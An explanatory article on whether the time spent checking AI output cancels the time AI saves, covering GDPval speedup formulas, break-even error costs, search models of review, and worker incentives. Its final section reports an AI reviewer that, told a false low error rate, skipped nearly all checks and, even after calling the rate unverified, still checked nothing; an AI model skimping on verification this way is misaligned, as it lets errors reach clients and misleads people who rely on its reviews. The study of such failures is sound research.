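# The cost of checking AI work, and whether it cancels the time AI saves

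## What checking AI work involves and how a net saving is defined

Checking AI work means finding out whether an AI system's output, such as a report, code or a medical note, is fit to use. The person who checks it has usually also told the system what to do, and usually has to fix any errors. Writers on the subject call this work the verification burden, the oversight burden or the verification tax. It matters because most claims about AI and productivity are about time, and a system that drafts a report in two minutes saves its user very little if the report takes an hour to check. Researchers disagree about how much of the saving remains after checking, partly because they measure different things.

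### One brief, from request to use

*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) gives the example of a one-page brief with figures from three companies' filings, which takes an analyst ninety minutes by hand. With an AI system, the analyst first specifies the job (which companies, which quarter, which figures, what layout) and then waits for a draft. Whether the analyst loses time by waiting depends on what they do meanwhile. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems and has run two trials of AI-assisted programming, found that some developers struggled to report how long a task had taken because they often worked on something unrelated while the AI ran.

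Then the analyst compares each figure in the draft with the filings. Karen Feigh, a cognitive engineer at Georgia Tech, points out in *Catching AI's mistakes is a mental burden* (2026, republished by the Kansas Press Association) that people generally know when something they are writing is finished. A checker doesn't know whether or where there is an error, and so has no clear point at which to stop. If the analyst finds errors, they have to correct them by hand, prompt the AI again or, at worst, redo the whole brief. The corrected draft may then need another check. *Human Oversight and Overload* (2026), a review of hidden costs in AI-assisted software engineering, also counts the effort of integrating the output into a finished system, which can be a large job for code but for a brief might just mean pasting a table into a slide.

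So far, the whole burden has fallen on the analyst or the analyst's employer. If a wrong figure gets through, the burden falls on whoever finds it or acts on it. In April 2026 the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell filed an emergency motion in a Manhattan bankruptcy court that contained fabricated citations and other AI errors. The opposing lawyers caught them, as the Oxford scholar Carl Benedikt Frey recounts in Social Europe's *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution* (2026). *AI Debt* (2026) treats such cases as a kind of borrowing in which someone other than the borrower often repays, as when judges, teachers and clients correct what somebody else produced too quickly.

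Gross time saved is the time AI removes from producing a first version, before anyone checks it. Net time saved is the unaided time minus all the human time spent with AI, including specifying, waiting, checking and repairing. In Lijo's example, the task takes 90 minutes unaided. One analyst checks the AI draft, finds and fixes two wrong figures, and finishes in 34 minutes, for a net saving of 56. A colleague reads the same draft, likes it and finishes in six minutes. Getting a first version takes roughly those six minutes, so the gross saving is about 84 minutes, and checking and repair reduce it by about 28.

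Published figures are often closer to gross savings than to net savings. For *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025), Anthropic had its model Claude read 100,000 conversations and estimate how long each task would take with and without AI. Claude estimated that the tasks would take about 90 minutes on average without AI, and that AI cut that time by about 80%. Anthropic says it could not count the time people spent outside the chat, including checking Claude's work.

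The error rate is the share of AI outputs with a fault that would make the task's owner send them back, so a brief with two wrong figures counts once. An escaped error is a fault that gets past any checking and reaches whoever uses the work. The number of escaped errors depends on the checking as well as the error rate. Almost no errors may escape from a system that errs in 30% of drafts if a careful person checks them all. If nobody checks the drafts, every error escapes, even if the system errs in only 2% of them.

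A line-by-line comparison with the source misses some faults. Suppose the analyst's firm always reports operating margin before restructuring charges, and nobody told the AI. The brief would match the filings and still be wrong for its reader. Writing the brief is therefore a context-dependent task, meaning one whose correct result depends on local facts, standards or history that the AI did not have. Anthropic found a mild case of this when it tested Claude's time estimates on software tasks. Claude saw only the title and description of each ticket, while the developers knew the code and how long similar jobs had taken. The developers' estimates matched the order of the actual times somewhat better, with a rank correlation of 0.50 against Claude's 0.44.

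### Costs paid once and costs paid for every brief

Specifying, checking and repair take time on every brief, while setup is done once per type of task. Someone has to write standing instructions, connect the system to the filings, collect briefs with known answers and run the system on them to see how often it goes wrong. If setup takes forty hours and the net saving is 56 minutes a brief, the firm recovers the setup time at about the forty-third brief. A team that writes three hundred briefs a year would get there in under two months, but one that writes twenty would need more than two years and should probably keep writing them by hand for now.

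Ahuja (2026), in *The Checking Problem*, tested four AI models on six kinds of document work from regulated finance. The paper examined both the one-off checks a system must pass before a firm accepts it and how much of its output people must keep reviewing afterwards. Ahuja argues that the continuing review determines whether AI produces a net saving. It does so even if a person reviews everything when checking takes much less work than producing, as in copying fixed fields out of a fund document, but not when checking takes nearly as long as deciding. Some one-off checks can also recur, because Ahuja lists stable behaviour across model versions among the requirements for production use, and a firm that changes models has to establish that again.

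Estimates of savings tend to cover little beyond the recurring costs of a case that goes smoothly. *Agentic AI for Commercial Insurance Underwriting with Adversarial Self-Critique* (2026) reports that AI cut the time to process an insurance case from 120 minutes to 30, with 5 to 10 minutes for the underwriter's review and adjustments. It puts the labour saved at $60–75 a case, against about 55 cents for running the model (Claude Sonnet 4.5, with a second AI pass to criticise the first). The calculation excludes queues, exceptions and rework, which could account for much of the human time.

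### Why a stopwatch can mislead

Measured up to handover, the analyst who did not check took six minutes rather than 34, but the brief went out with two wrong figures. Lijo describes the 28 minutes saved as borrowed, at an interest rate that depends on who finds the mistakes and when. Skipping the check saves time overall only if correcting the brief, and anything people did because of it, takes less than 28 minutes. Lijo's title refers to the efficiency engineer Frank Gilbreth, who saved 44 seconds by shaving with two razors at once but lost two minutes bandaging his throat.

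Lockey and Gillespie (2025) report in *AI 'workslop' is creating unnecessary extra work* that 66% of employees who use AI at work have relied on its output without evaluating it. This figure is a share of people, so it doesn't show how much AI output goes unchecked. It still gives reason to doubt studies that measure only time, because some of the time savings credited to AI may come from skipped checks.

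Lijo therefore asks for two numbers from any study that compares people working with AI and people working without it. One is the proportional change in human time, from receiving the task to handing over the result:

time saved = 1 − (average time with AI ÷ average time without AI)

The other is the difference in escaped errors:

extra escaped errors = share of finished work with a fault, with AI − share with a fault, without AI

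To get the second number, someone has to audit finished work from both arms of the study without knowing which arm each piece came from. The no-AI arm needs the same audit because people also make mistakes without AI, and only the difference between the arms should be attributed to AI. The audit doesn't have to catch every fault. If it misses the same share of faults in both arms, it will understate any difference between them but cannot create one.

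AI sometimes improves both speed and accuracy, and this counts as an improvement without having to weigh minutes against errors. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) studied people reviewing requests for default judgments, the rulings that courts issue when a defendant fails to respond. Reviewers with an AI assistant were 24% to 34% faster and also more accurate.

Even measuring time takes some care. In METR's trial of early 2025, experienced open-source developers took 19% longer on their tasks when they could use AI. Lijo reanalyzed the data, which covered 246 tasks by 16 developers, and found that AI added 24% to total hours. Both figures are right, because the 19% describes the typical task and the 24% describes the whole workload. In METR's follow-up, which began in August 2025, differences in quality also complicated the comparison. Some developers said that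 their finished work differed depending on whether they were allowed to use AI, for example in how many tests or how much documentation they wrote, so the difference in minutes did not compare equivalent work.

### The break-even error cost

When AI saves time but lets more errors through, someone has to weigh minutes against errors. The break-even error cost is the later cost of one escaped error at which the time saved is exactly cancelled:

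break-even error cost = minutes saved per task ÷ extra escaped errors per task

Suppose an AI system saves 18 minutes per task but lets through 3 extra errors per 100 tasks. Over 100 tasks it saves 1,800 minutes, so it breaks even if each extra error takes 600 minutes, or ten hours, to deal with, and saves time overall if each takes less. If an error takes 200 minutes, the organisation keeps 12 of the 18 minutes saved on each task. If it takes 1,000, the organisation loses 12 minutes on each task, even though its staff appear to be working faster. Where AI makes people slower but more accurate, the test reverses, and the system saves time overall only if an error takes longer to deal with than the break-even figure.

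Lijo borrowed the idea from health economics, where analysts divide the extra cost of a treatment by the extra health it buys. Its attraction is that a study can report the number without knowing what an error costs. A bank and a school newsletter could use the same system, with the same break-even of 600 minutes, and reasonably reach opposite decisions. (The cost of an error also governs how long it is worth checking for one.)

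Lijo also calculated the break-even for an experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues, who gave consultants a task they had chosen because GPT-4 handled it badly. Consultants without AI took 37.7 minutes on average and got the right answer 84.5% of the time. Those with GPT-4 and a short overview of prompting took 26.2 minutes and were right 60.0% of the time. They saved 11.5 minutes but produced 24.5 more wrong answers per hundred, which gives a break-even of about 47 minutes per extra wrong answer. For consultants who had GPT-4 without the overview, it was about 49. Few clients are likely to lose so little from wrong advice. The result can't be used to estimate AI's effect on consulting, because GPT-4 is far behind current models and the task was chosen to be hard for it, but it shows how quickly a respectable time saving loses its value when errors are common.

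### The two positions

The dispute is over how much of the gross saving remains after checking, repair and escaped errors. Frey expects that often little will, and he calls the loss a verification tax. He argues that wherever someone is accountable for a result, AI output is only a draft, and the net gain is the time saved on drafting minus the time spent making sure the draft can be trusted. The economists Christian Catalini, Xiang Hui and Jane Wu make a related argument in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026). The cost of automating a task falls steeply, while human checking, in MIT Sloan's summary of Catalini's view, stays on a plateau because biology and time limit it. Chen and Stratton (2026) add field evidence for this side in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*. They followed 718 firms and found that AI tools raised coding productivity but that the gains did not fully reach software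 output. For AI agents, they trace the shortfall to a bottleneck in code review.

Popular accounts claim more than this evidence supports. Wilkins (2026), in *AI Is Still So Riddled With Errors*, reads Feigh's article as explaining why AI is more trouble than it is worth. But Feigh wrote that the studies establish only that the speed of generating output is an incomplete measure of productivity, not that there is a universal verification tax.

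Others think that AI saves much more time than checking takes, and that checking time is shrinking. In One Useful Thing's *Management as AI superpower*, Ethan Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship at the University of Pennsylvania, considers a professional task that takes seven hours. He assumes that the AI succeeds 72% of the time, that an expert needs an hour to evaluate each result, and that the expert redoes the failures by hand. He puts the average saving at three hours. (His inputs give about four before any time for writing prompts.) If a task takes an hour and checking takes thirty minutes, he would delegate it only when the AI is very likely to succeed. *The End of Code Review* (2026) goes further. Developers at large organisations spend 10–15% of their working hours reviewing code, and the paper argues that AI agents now catch so many defects that human review is no longer worth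 the time. That conclusion depends on the second measure, since it requires that escaped errors do not rise much when people stop reviewing.

People who argue that checking AI work cancels the time it saves often cite METR's early 2025 trial, in which developers were 19% slower with AI. In METR's later trial, returning developers were an estimated 18% faster with AI and new recruits 4% faster, though both ranges of uncertainty include no effect. METR considers these later estimates weak evidence and probably too low, because many developers held back tasks they did not want to do without AI.

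Some of the disagreement comes from confusing gross savings with net savings, which subtract the time spent on checking and repair. If AI cuts a 90-minute task by 80%, the gross saving is 72 minutes, and checking and repair would have to take all 72 to cancel it. That seems unlikely for a brief whose figures an analyst can look up, but more plausible for a legal argument, where the checker may have to repeat much of the research. Failed outputs also reduce the saving. Anthropic (2026) found that accounting for them lowered its estimate of AI's contribution to annual US productivity growth from 1.8 percentage points to between 1.0 and 1.2. That adjustment doesn't include the time people spend finding out which tasks failed.

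## The time cost of reviewing every output

OpenAI has estimated how long it takes to find out which outputs failed for office work. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark of 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, including lawyers, nurses, film editors and mechanical engineers. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience built the tasks from their own work. Each task consists of a request, often with reference files, and the deliverable the professional produced in response, such as a document, spreadsheet or video.

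The comparison of people and models uses 220 of these tasks. Other experts in the same occupation read the request and files, ranked two or more unlabelled deliverables, and wrote down their reasons. Each model attempted each task three times, and three graders judged each attempt. The grading was not perfectly blind, because Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. The best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the human deliverable in 47.6% of comparisons.

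Axios' *Bots are elbowing out humans in skill at office work* (2025) reported that leading models could complete the benchmark's tasks roughly a hundred times faster than people. That figure compares the model's running time with the expert's working time, so it leaves out the time a person spends on the draft afterwards. Patwardhan and colleagues also calculated the speedup with an expert reviewing every draft, and found that it almost disappeared.

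### Expected time with one try or several

Suppose an expert asks a model for a draft, reviews it, uses it if it is good enough, and otherwise does the whole task by hand. Call the model's running time M, the review time R and the unaided time H. The acceptance rate, a, is the share of drafts that the reviewer judges good enough to use. Every task costs M + R, and the share of tasks that fail, 1 − a, costs H as well:

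expected time = M + R + (1 − a) × H

On the 220 tasks, an expert takes an average of 404 minutes to do a task and 109 minutes to review the model's output. GPT-5 ran about 90 times as fast as the expert worked, or about 4.5 minutes per task, and its win rate against the expert was 39%. If the expert accepts outputs at that rate and redoes the other 61% of tasks, the average time per task is 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes. This saves the expert 44 minutes per task, a speedup of 1.12.

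The expert could also ask for another draft when one fails. A second draft is needed only if the first fails, a third only if the first two fail, and so on. If the expert gives up after n tries and does the task by hand, the sum is:

expected time = (M + R) × [1 − (1 − a)ⁿ] ÷ a + (1 − a)ⁿ × H

As n grows, the chance of having to do the task by hand approaches zero. The expected time approaches (M + R) ÷ a, because getting a good draft takes 1 ÷ a attempts on average. For GPT-5, that is 113.5 ÷ 0.39, or 291 minutes, a speedup of 1.39.

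Patwardhan and colleagues give these figures for four OpenAI models:

| Model | Win rate | Speedup, model time only | Speedup, one try | Speedup, repeated tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327 | 0.87 | 0.46 |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161 | 1.08 | 1.28 |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90 | 1.12 | 1.39 |

Using GPT-4o, the fastest model, made the work slower. An expert who tried it once on each task would have needed about 464 minutes, compared with 404 without it, and one who kept asking until a good draft arrived would have needed more than 14 hours. Review also reduces the financial savings. GPT-5 costs 474 times less than an expert if nobody checks its work, but only 1.18 times less with one reviewed try and 1.63 times less with repeated tries.

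### The break-even acceptance rate and the ceiling

Getting a draft from the model and reviewing it saves time only when the acceptance rate exceeds (M + R) ÷ H, the time this takes divided by the time needed to do the task without AI. For GPT-5 that ratio is 113.5 ÷ 404, so more than about 28% of drafts have to be accepted.

The same threshold applies to each retry, because a retry takes another M + R and spares the expert the full task with probability a. If a model falls below the threshold, retrying loses more time, which is why GPT-4o drops from 0.87 with one try to 0.46 with repeated tries. At 29%, o4-mini is barely worth using however many times the expert tries.

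If the model never failed, the expert would never have to redo its work, but would still spend 109 minutes reviewing each draft because they wouldn't know it was good. The speedup would be 404 ÷ 113.5, or about 3.6, and even a model that wrote its drafts instantly would only reach 3.7. Lijo identifies this as a case of Amdahl's law, the rule in computing that the part of a job you can't speed up limits how fast the whole can go. A better model can bring the user closer to this limit, but raising the limit requires reviewing faster or not reviewing everything.

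### What the formula assumes

The least realistic assumption is probably that the expert throws away every failed draft and starts again. A report with a clumsy chart counts as a failure if the human version was better, but fixing the chart doesn't take 404 minutes. Patwardhan and colleagues asked additional experts to rate a set of GPT-5 drafts that had lost to the human version. In about 29% of the ratings, the experts called the draft "bad" or "catastrophic", and in roughly half they found it acceptable but weaker than the human version. In the other 23%, they judged GPT-5's draft to be better.

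If experts redid only the bad and catastrophic drafts and used the rest as is, they would redo about 18% of all drafts instead of 61%. The expected time would fall to about 185 minutes and the speedup would rise to 2.2. These estimates are somewhat optimistic, since people would presumably tidy up the weaker drafts before using them. Lijo reports a range instead of guessing how long a fix takes. The speedup is 1.12 if every failure needs a full redo and 3.56 if fixes take no time.

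A win rate is a poor stand-in for an acceptance rate. In the same ratings, many losing drafts were fit to use, and some winning drafts may not have been, because the expert's deliverable can also be bad. Graders agreed on which deliverable was better only 71% of the time. On balance, the 39% figure for GPT-5 probably understates how many drafts a reasonable reviewer would accept.

The figure for repeated tries also assumes that each new draft has the same chance of success, however many have failed, but some tasks are hard for a model every time. In *Joules-to-GDP*, Zeinali, Saad-Falcon and colleagues (2026) ran GLM 5.2, a model with publicly available weights, several times on the same 220 tasks and had another AI model compare the results with experts' work. GLM 5.2 won or tied on about 58% of tasks. If its attempts were independent, the verdicts on two attempts would agree about 51% of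 the time, but they agreed on 171 of the 220 tasks, or 78%. This implies that after a failed first draft, the second succeeded only about 27% of the time, which is roughly the break-even rate, so someone who simply reran the model would gain very little. Patwardhan and colleagues think their formula is too harsh on retries, because a person would tell the model what was wrong and would review the second draft faster. Both points seem right, but the first applies to users who rerun the model without feedback and the second to users who explain what went wrong.

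The 109 minutes is an estimate based on grading, not ordinary review. Graders had to read at least two deliverables, rank them and justify the ranking, and the figure covers only the first time each grader saw a task. This suggests that reviewing a single draft would be quicker. But graders could compare the model's version with the expert's, which made missing sections easy to notice, and they didn't have to trace every number to its source. An analyst who has to sign off the figures might take longer.

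Uncertainty about the review time has a large effect on these results. If review takes half as long, the break-even acceptance rate for GPT-5 falls to 15% and the ceiling rises to 6.8. If it takes twice as long, the rate rises to 55% and the ceiling falls to 1.8. Ethan Mollick's seven-hour example, which has the same form as this formula, allowed one hour for review, and GDPval does not rule out that figure for an expert who knows the job well.

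The unaided time is also less certain than it looks. Experts reported their own times, which other reviewers then checked for plausibility. Models won less often on longer tasks, so the failures fall disproportionately on the work that takes longest to redo. A calculation from overall averages therefore underestimates the time spent redoing work.

The formula also assumes that the expert accepts every good draft and rejects every bad one. About 3% of the ratings of losing GPT-5 drafts were "catastrophic", a category that includes wrong diagnoses and advice to commit fraud. That is nearly 2% of all drafts. Suppose reviewers miss a quarter of them, so that about one task in 200 ends in a catastrophic error that the unaided expert would not have made. At 44 minutes saved per task, 200 tasks save 8,800 minutes, or about 147 hours, so the saving disappears if the average catastrophic error causes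 a loss equivalent to 147 hours of work. Many mistakes in a slide deck take less time than that to fix, but the loss from a wrong diagnosis could easily be greater.

The formula leaves out the time spent reviewing human work. If a supervisor spends 109 minutes reviewing every deliverable that a person writes, the unaided job takes 513 minutes. GPT-5's speedup with one try then rises from 1.12 to 1.20, provided an AI draft needs only one review. If the expert reviews the draft and the supervisor then reviews the work the expert hands over, the speedup is only 1.09.

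The calculation also leaves out the time it takes to specify the task. GDPval's requests were already written and unusually complete, and GPT-5 did worse when the researchers shortened them.

### Recomputing with newer models

Scores on GDPval rose quickly after the paper. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (December 2025) reports 70.9% wins or ties for GPT-5.2. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (April 2026) reports 84.9% for GPT-5.5, 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. These scores are probably comparable with the paper's 39% for GPT-5, although Patwardhan and colleagues define their win rate as the share of drafts rated better than the expert's, which would exclude ties. The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 lands to top Google's Gemini 3 in the AI benchmark game* lists GPT-5 at 38.8% beside GPT-5.2's 70.9%, so the paper's figure probably includes ties too.

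GPT-5.5's score is the most recent from OpenAI that can be used in the formula. By July 2026, OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) was reporting a variant, GDPval-AA v2, as Elo ratings, which rank models against one another and don't show how often a model matches an expert. The launch tables in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, from September, have no GDPval result.

GPT-5.5's running time on these tasks is less certain. It could be as short as GPT-5's 4.5 minutes. OpenAI said that GPT-5.2 worked at more than 11 times the speed of experts, which allows up to about 37 minutes a task. The table below uses both values and keeps the 2025 figures for review and unaided work.

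| Minutes per task | GPT-5 | GPT-5.5, fast | GPT-5.5, slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting for the model | 4.5 | 4.5 | 37 |
| Reviewing the draft | 109 | 109 | 109 |
| Redoing failures | 246 | 61 | 61 |
| Total with one try | 360 | 175 | 207 |
| Speedup, one try | 1.12 | 2.3 | 2.0 |
| Speedup, repeated tries | 1.39 | 3.0 | 2.3 |

With GPT-5, redoing failed drafts takes up more than two-thirds of the expected time. With GPT-5.5, review takes the largest share, at 62% of the total if the model is fast and 53% if it is slow. At an acceptance rate of about 73%, review and redoing failed drafts each take 109 minutes, and above that rate review takes longer.

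Each extra percentage point of acceptance saves about four minutes a task, so going from 84.9% to 100% would save 61 minutes. Halving the review time would save nearly as much, 55 minutes, without any improvement in the model. If experts repair failed drafts instead of redoing them, failures take even less time and review makes up an even larger share of the total.

The main weakness of this recalculation is that nobody timed the reviews of GPT-5.5's drafts. The 109-minute figure comes from grading 2025 models. A cleaner draft might be quicker to read, or its remaining faults might be harder to find. Still, the calculation shows that a model that matches experts 85% of the time falls far short of making the experts a hundred times faster, and makes them about twice as fast under this procedure.

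### Recorded times for experts using AI

Most people go back and forth with the model, keeping the good parts of a draft and rewriting the rest, whereas the formula assumes they either accept it whole or start over. Zeinali and colleagues had records of experts working this way on the 220 GDPval tasks, using Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 through an ordinary chat window. The recorded time covers setup, prompting, monitoring, waiting, review and correction. The records for experts without AI include the time they spent checking their own work, so this comparison also addresses one of the gaps in the GDPval calculation.

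With occupations weighted by their importance in the economy, experts using AI spent about 23% less time on average, a speedup of about 1.3. Given Claude Opus 4.7's acceptance rate of 80.3%, the formula would have predicted a speedup between 1.8 and 2.1, depending on how long the model ran.

The recorded saving is imprecise. Its 95% interval runs from 5% more time with AI to 46% less, so AI may have saved no time. The estimate also covers only the tasks on which GLM 5.2, working alone, matched the assisted expert, so the saving over all 220 tasks may differ. Different people did the work with and without AI, which adds noise. The tasks also took less time in these records than in OpenAI's (a median of 2.3 hours without AI, compared with 5), which leaves less time for AI to save.

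Some of the time probably went into improving the work. GLM 5.2 matched or beat the assisted experts' work only about half as often as it did the unaided experts' work, which suggests that the assisted work was better. The judge was an AI model that agreed with human experts on 23 of 32 comparisons, so this is moderate evidence. If the judge was right, the 23% time saving understates what the experts gained from AI, because their work also improved. However, nobody checked the finished work for errors the experts had missed.

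Zeinali and colleagues also report a much larger saving for GLM 5.2 working alone, 1.64 hours (98 minutes) of expert time per task. This is close to a gross saving, because it counts the expert's full time as saved whenever the model's output wins or ties, and subtracts the model's running time but no time for human review. Someone would have to review the outputs to find out which ones win or tie. If each review took 109 minutes, as in GDPval, it would more than cancel the saving. Reviews of these shorter tasks would probably be quicker, but they would have to take well under an hour to preserve most of the saving.

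## How much checking pays and what reviewers miss

The GDPval formula assumes that the expert spends a fixed 109 minutes on each draft and catches every bad one. Real reviewers choose how long to check, and they miss some errors. Lijo treats the choice of how long to check as a search problem, using mathematics that B. O. Koopman worked out for the US Navy in the 1940s. This gives a best checking time for each error rate and a threshold below which checking isn't worth the time.

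### Checking as a search

Suppose a draft contains one error that matters, and the reviewer has no idea where it is. If they look steadily, the chance of finding it within V minutes is

chance of finding the error = 1 − exp(−V ÷ k)

where k is the average time it takes to find an error that is there. When k is 5 minutes, the first five minutes of checking find 63% of errors, the next five find another 23%, and the five after that only 9%.

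Each error the reviewer finds takes R minutes to repair, and each escaped error costs c minutes later on. If q is the error rate, the expected cost of a draft from the moment checking starts is

expected minutes = V + q × [R × (1 − exp(−V ÷ k)) + c × exp(−V ÷ k)]

Another minute of checking pays if it cuts the expected cost of errors by more than a minute. In the first minute, the reviewer has roughly a 1-in-k chance of finding an error if there is one, and finding it saves c − R minutes. That minute therefore saves about q × (c − R) ÷ k. Setting this equal to one gives the error rate below which checking does not pay:

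threshold = k ÷ (c − R)

Above the threshold, the reviewer should carry on until an extra minute saves exactly one minute, which happens at

best checking time = k × ln(q ÷ threshold)

Take k as 5 minutes, a repair time of 10 minutes and an escaped error that costs 600 minutes, or ten hours. The threshold is 5 ÷ 590, or about 0.85%, and the formula gives these results:

| Error rate | Best checking time | Share of errors caught | Escaped errors per 1,000 drafts |
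|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 17.8 minutes | 97% | 8.5 |
| 10% | 12.3 minutes | 92% | 8.5 |
| 3% | 6.3 minutes | 72% | 8.5 |
| 1% | 0.8 minutes | 15% | 8.5 |
| 0.5% | none | 0% | 5 |

At a 10% error rate, twelve minutes of checking cuts the expected time lost on a draft from 60 minutes to 18, including the check. At 1%, which is close to the rate below which checking stops saving time, the best check takes about 50 seconds and saves only four seconds overall, so a reviewer loses almost nothing by skipping it.

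### Better AI and misplaced trust

The number of errors that escape review stays the same as the AI's error rate falls from 30% to 1%. The reviewer stops when the chance that a draft still contains a hidden error has dropped to 0.85%, because after that another minute of checking costs more than it saves. With a more accurate AI system, they reach that point sooner. Cutting the error rate from 10% to 1% therefore saves about 12 minutes a draft, but clients receive just as many wrong briefs. Greater accuracy reduces escaped errors only when the error rate is below 0.85%, and a firm would have to audit several hundred drafts to be confident that its rate was that low. Lijo lists this prediction as untested.

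Faster checking reduces escaped errors. If clearer sources halve k to 2.5 minutes, the threshold and the number of escaped errors also halve, and the best check at a 10% error rate shortens from 12 minutes to 8. Higher stakes also reduce escaped errors, but they call for longer checks. If an escaped error does ten times as much harm, the reviewer should check for about 12 minutes longer and will let through about a tenth as many.

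All this assumes that reviewers know the error rate. A reviewer who thinks it is 1% when it is really 10% checks each draft for under a minute instead of 12. Including the time saved by repairing fewer errors, they finish each draft about 12 minutes sooner. But 85 errors escape per 1,000 drafts instead of 8.5, and the extra errors add about 46 minutes per draft, so the net loss is 33.5 minutes per draft. In general, a reviewer who underestimates the error rate by a factor of m, but still checks a little, loses k × (m − 1 − ln m) minutes per draft.

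Overestimating how often drafts contain errors wastes less time than underestimating it, because the extra checking catches more errors. A reviewer who believes that every draft contains an error, when only 10% do, loses about 7 minutes a draft.

### How far this depends on the search curve

Some of these results depend on the assumption that the curve is exponential. When Lijo tried curves with other shapes, the best checking time no longer followed the logarithm of the error rate, and the number of escaped errors was no longer constant. If reviewers stop at the first error they find, the escape rate rises slightly as the AI system improves, from 0.60% when the system errs in 30% of drafts to 0.84% when it errs in 2%.

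The result about over-trust is more robust. Whatever the curve, expecting fewer errors never makes a reviewer check for longer or let fewer errors through. In 11 of Lijo's 12 comparisons using other curves, over-trust made the work both faster and worse. In the twelfth, it left speed, quality or both unchanged.

Some checks can also be finished. A brief with nine figures takes nine comparisons, and then no wrong figures are left to find. Reviewers can't find other errors however long they look, such as an operating margin that matches the filings but ignores a convention nobody told them about. If a fifth of errors are like that, about 2.8% of drafts go out wrong when the error rate is 10%, and 1.2% when it is 2%. In that case, a better system does produce more accurate work, and the flat column in the table understates accuracy.

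### When the worker doesn't bear the cost

Lijo's reviewer counts all the time lost to an escaped error, even though it is often someone else who loses that time. If an analyst expects to lose only 60 of the 600 minutes, checking is worthwhile for them only when the error rate is above 10%, rather than above 0.85%. At a 10% error rate, that analyst's best choice is not to check at all.

*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models this conflict. A worker chooses whether to do a task by hand or delegate it to AI, and how much effort to put into checking the result. If they find an error, they redo the task. Workers differ in how efficiently they do the task by hand and how reliably they catch AI errors. In the basic model, every worker judges the AI accurately and without bias, and does what is best for themselves.

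In the paper's worked example, people succeed at the task 75% of the time and the AI 65%. Success is worth 14 units more than failure to the worker and 26 more to the employer, who gives the worker's effort only 30% of its full weight. A worker who needs 2.5 units of effort to do the task by hand saves all of it by delegating without checking, and loses 1.4 units from the lower chance of success. Someone who is bad at catching errors will therefore delegate and not check. The employer loses 2.6 units from the extra failures and gains 0.75 from the reduced effort, so the worker's sensible choice leaves the employer worse off.

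The best checker in the example works at the same speed and also delegates, but catches 58% of the AI's errors. Their success rate rises to 80% for less than half the effort, and both sides gain.

Small differences in checking ability can change what workers do. On the example's scale from 0 to 1, a worker of this speed does no checking with an ability of 0.17, but puts in about half of the maximum effort with an ability of 0.3. A faster worker, who needs only one unit of effort to do the task by hand, switches suddenly from doing everything by hand to delegating everything when their ability passes about 0.35. Just above that point they check fairly hard but catch only 35% of the AI's errors, so the slight increase in checking ability lowers their success rate from 75% to 74%.

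The switch is sudden because the worker's payoff changes in proportion to the share of work they delegate, so their best choice is to delegate all of it or none. When Huang and colleagues added a cost that rises with the amount delegated, some workers delegated only part of the work and the switch became more gradual.

More accurate AI can also lower the quality of work. If the AI's success rate rises to 70% and the faster worker is a poor checker, they stop doing the task by hand, which succeeds 75% of the time, and pass on unchecked AI output instead. Over-trust makes such losses more common in the model. Paying workers for visible checking makes these losses rarer, though the effect varies by worker.

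Purely as an illustration, Huang and colleagues fit the model to one clinician who read 38 cases with and without AI. The clinician got 17 entirely right alone, the AI got 14, and the clinician with AI got 15 in about a third less time. Under the fitted model, the clinician caught only 9% of the AI's errors and should have worked alone. Differences of one to three cases are far too small to test the theory.

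### The consultants experiment

Better evidence comes from the experiment that Lijo used for the break-even calculation. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2023 experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. The researchers asked 373 of them to advise a company's chief executive on which of its brands had the most potential for growth. A spreadsheet seemed to contain everything they needed, but interview notes held details that changed the answer, and GPT-4 needed the consultant's guidance to get it right.

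| Group | Average time | Correct answers | Break-even error cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 37.7 minutes | 84.5% | – |
| GPT-4 | 30.9 minutes | 70.6% | 49 minutes |
| GPT-4 and an overview of prompting | 26.2 minutes | 60.0% | 47 minutes |

The overview made consultants faster still and probably less accurate (the difference in accuracy between the two AI groups is only marginally significant).

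Wrong recommendations written with AI were also more convincing than wrong ones written without it. Graders who did not know the right answer rated the ones written with AI about 1.4 to 1.8 points higher for coherence, out of 10, after adjusting for differences between the consultants. A manager who reads the finished work would presumably find those errors harder to spot.

Over-trust would explain these results. The other 385 consultants, who worked on product-development tasks that suited GPT-4, were about 25% faster with it and produced better work, and the brand question did not look obviously different from those tasks. Another possible explanation is that the stakes were low. Performance could affect the consultants' bonuses, but no client was going to act on the advice, so they may have judged the AI correctly and decided that checking wasn't worth the trouble. Lijo points out that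 the published data can't be used to distinguish between these explanations, but an experiment in which people were told the AI's error rate could.

### An AI reviewer with a false error rate

Lijo ran that kind of experiment on an AI reviewer. Claude Sonnet 5.5 checked briefs that each contained nine figures from company filings, and in some briefs Lijo had made one figure wrong. The reviewer could look up one line of a company's accounts at a time. Its instructions counted each lookup as 3 minutes and each missed error as ten hours, so a full check took 27 minutes and saved time on average if more than 4.5% of briefs contained an error.

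When the reviewer had the true error rate, it checked more as the rate rose, but not gradually, as the search model implies. In 96% of reviews it looked up either none or all nine of the figures, and it switched from none to all at an error rate between 2% and 5%. Partial checks would have helped somewhat, because in a separate test the reviewer caught 32% of planted errors with one lookup and 48% with three.

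Lijo then told the reviewer that 3% of drafts contained an error when 30% did. The reviewer looked up nothing in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the finished briefs contained a wrong figure, compared with none when it had the true rate. By the time values in its instructions, trusting the drafts too much saved 21 minutes of checking per brief but added 135 minutes for missed errors. The reviewer missed planted errors only in lines it didn't look up. A warning to treat the stated error rate as unverified hardly helped. In 26 of 40 reviews with the warning, the reviewer described the rate as unverified and then checked nothing.

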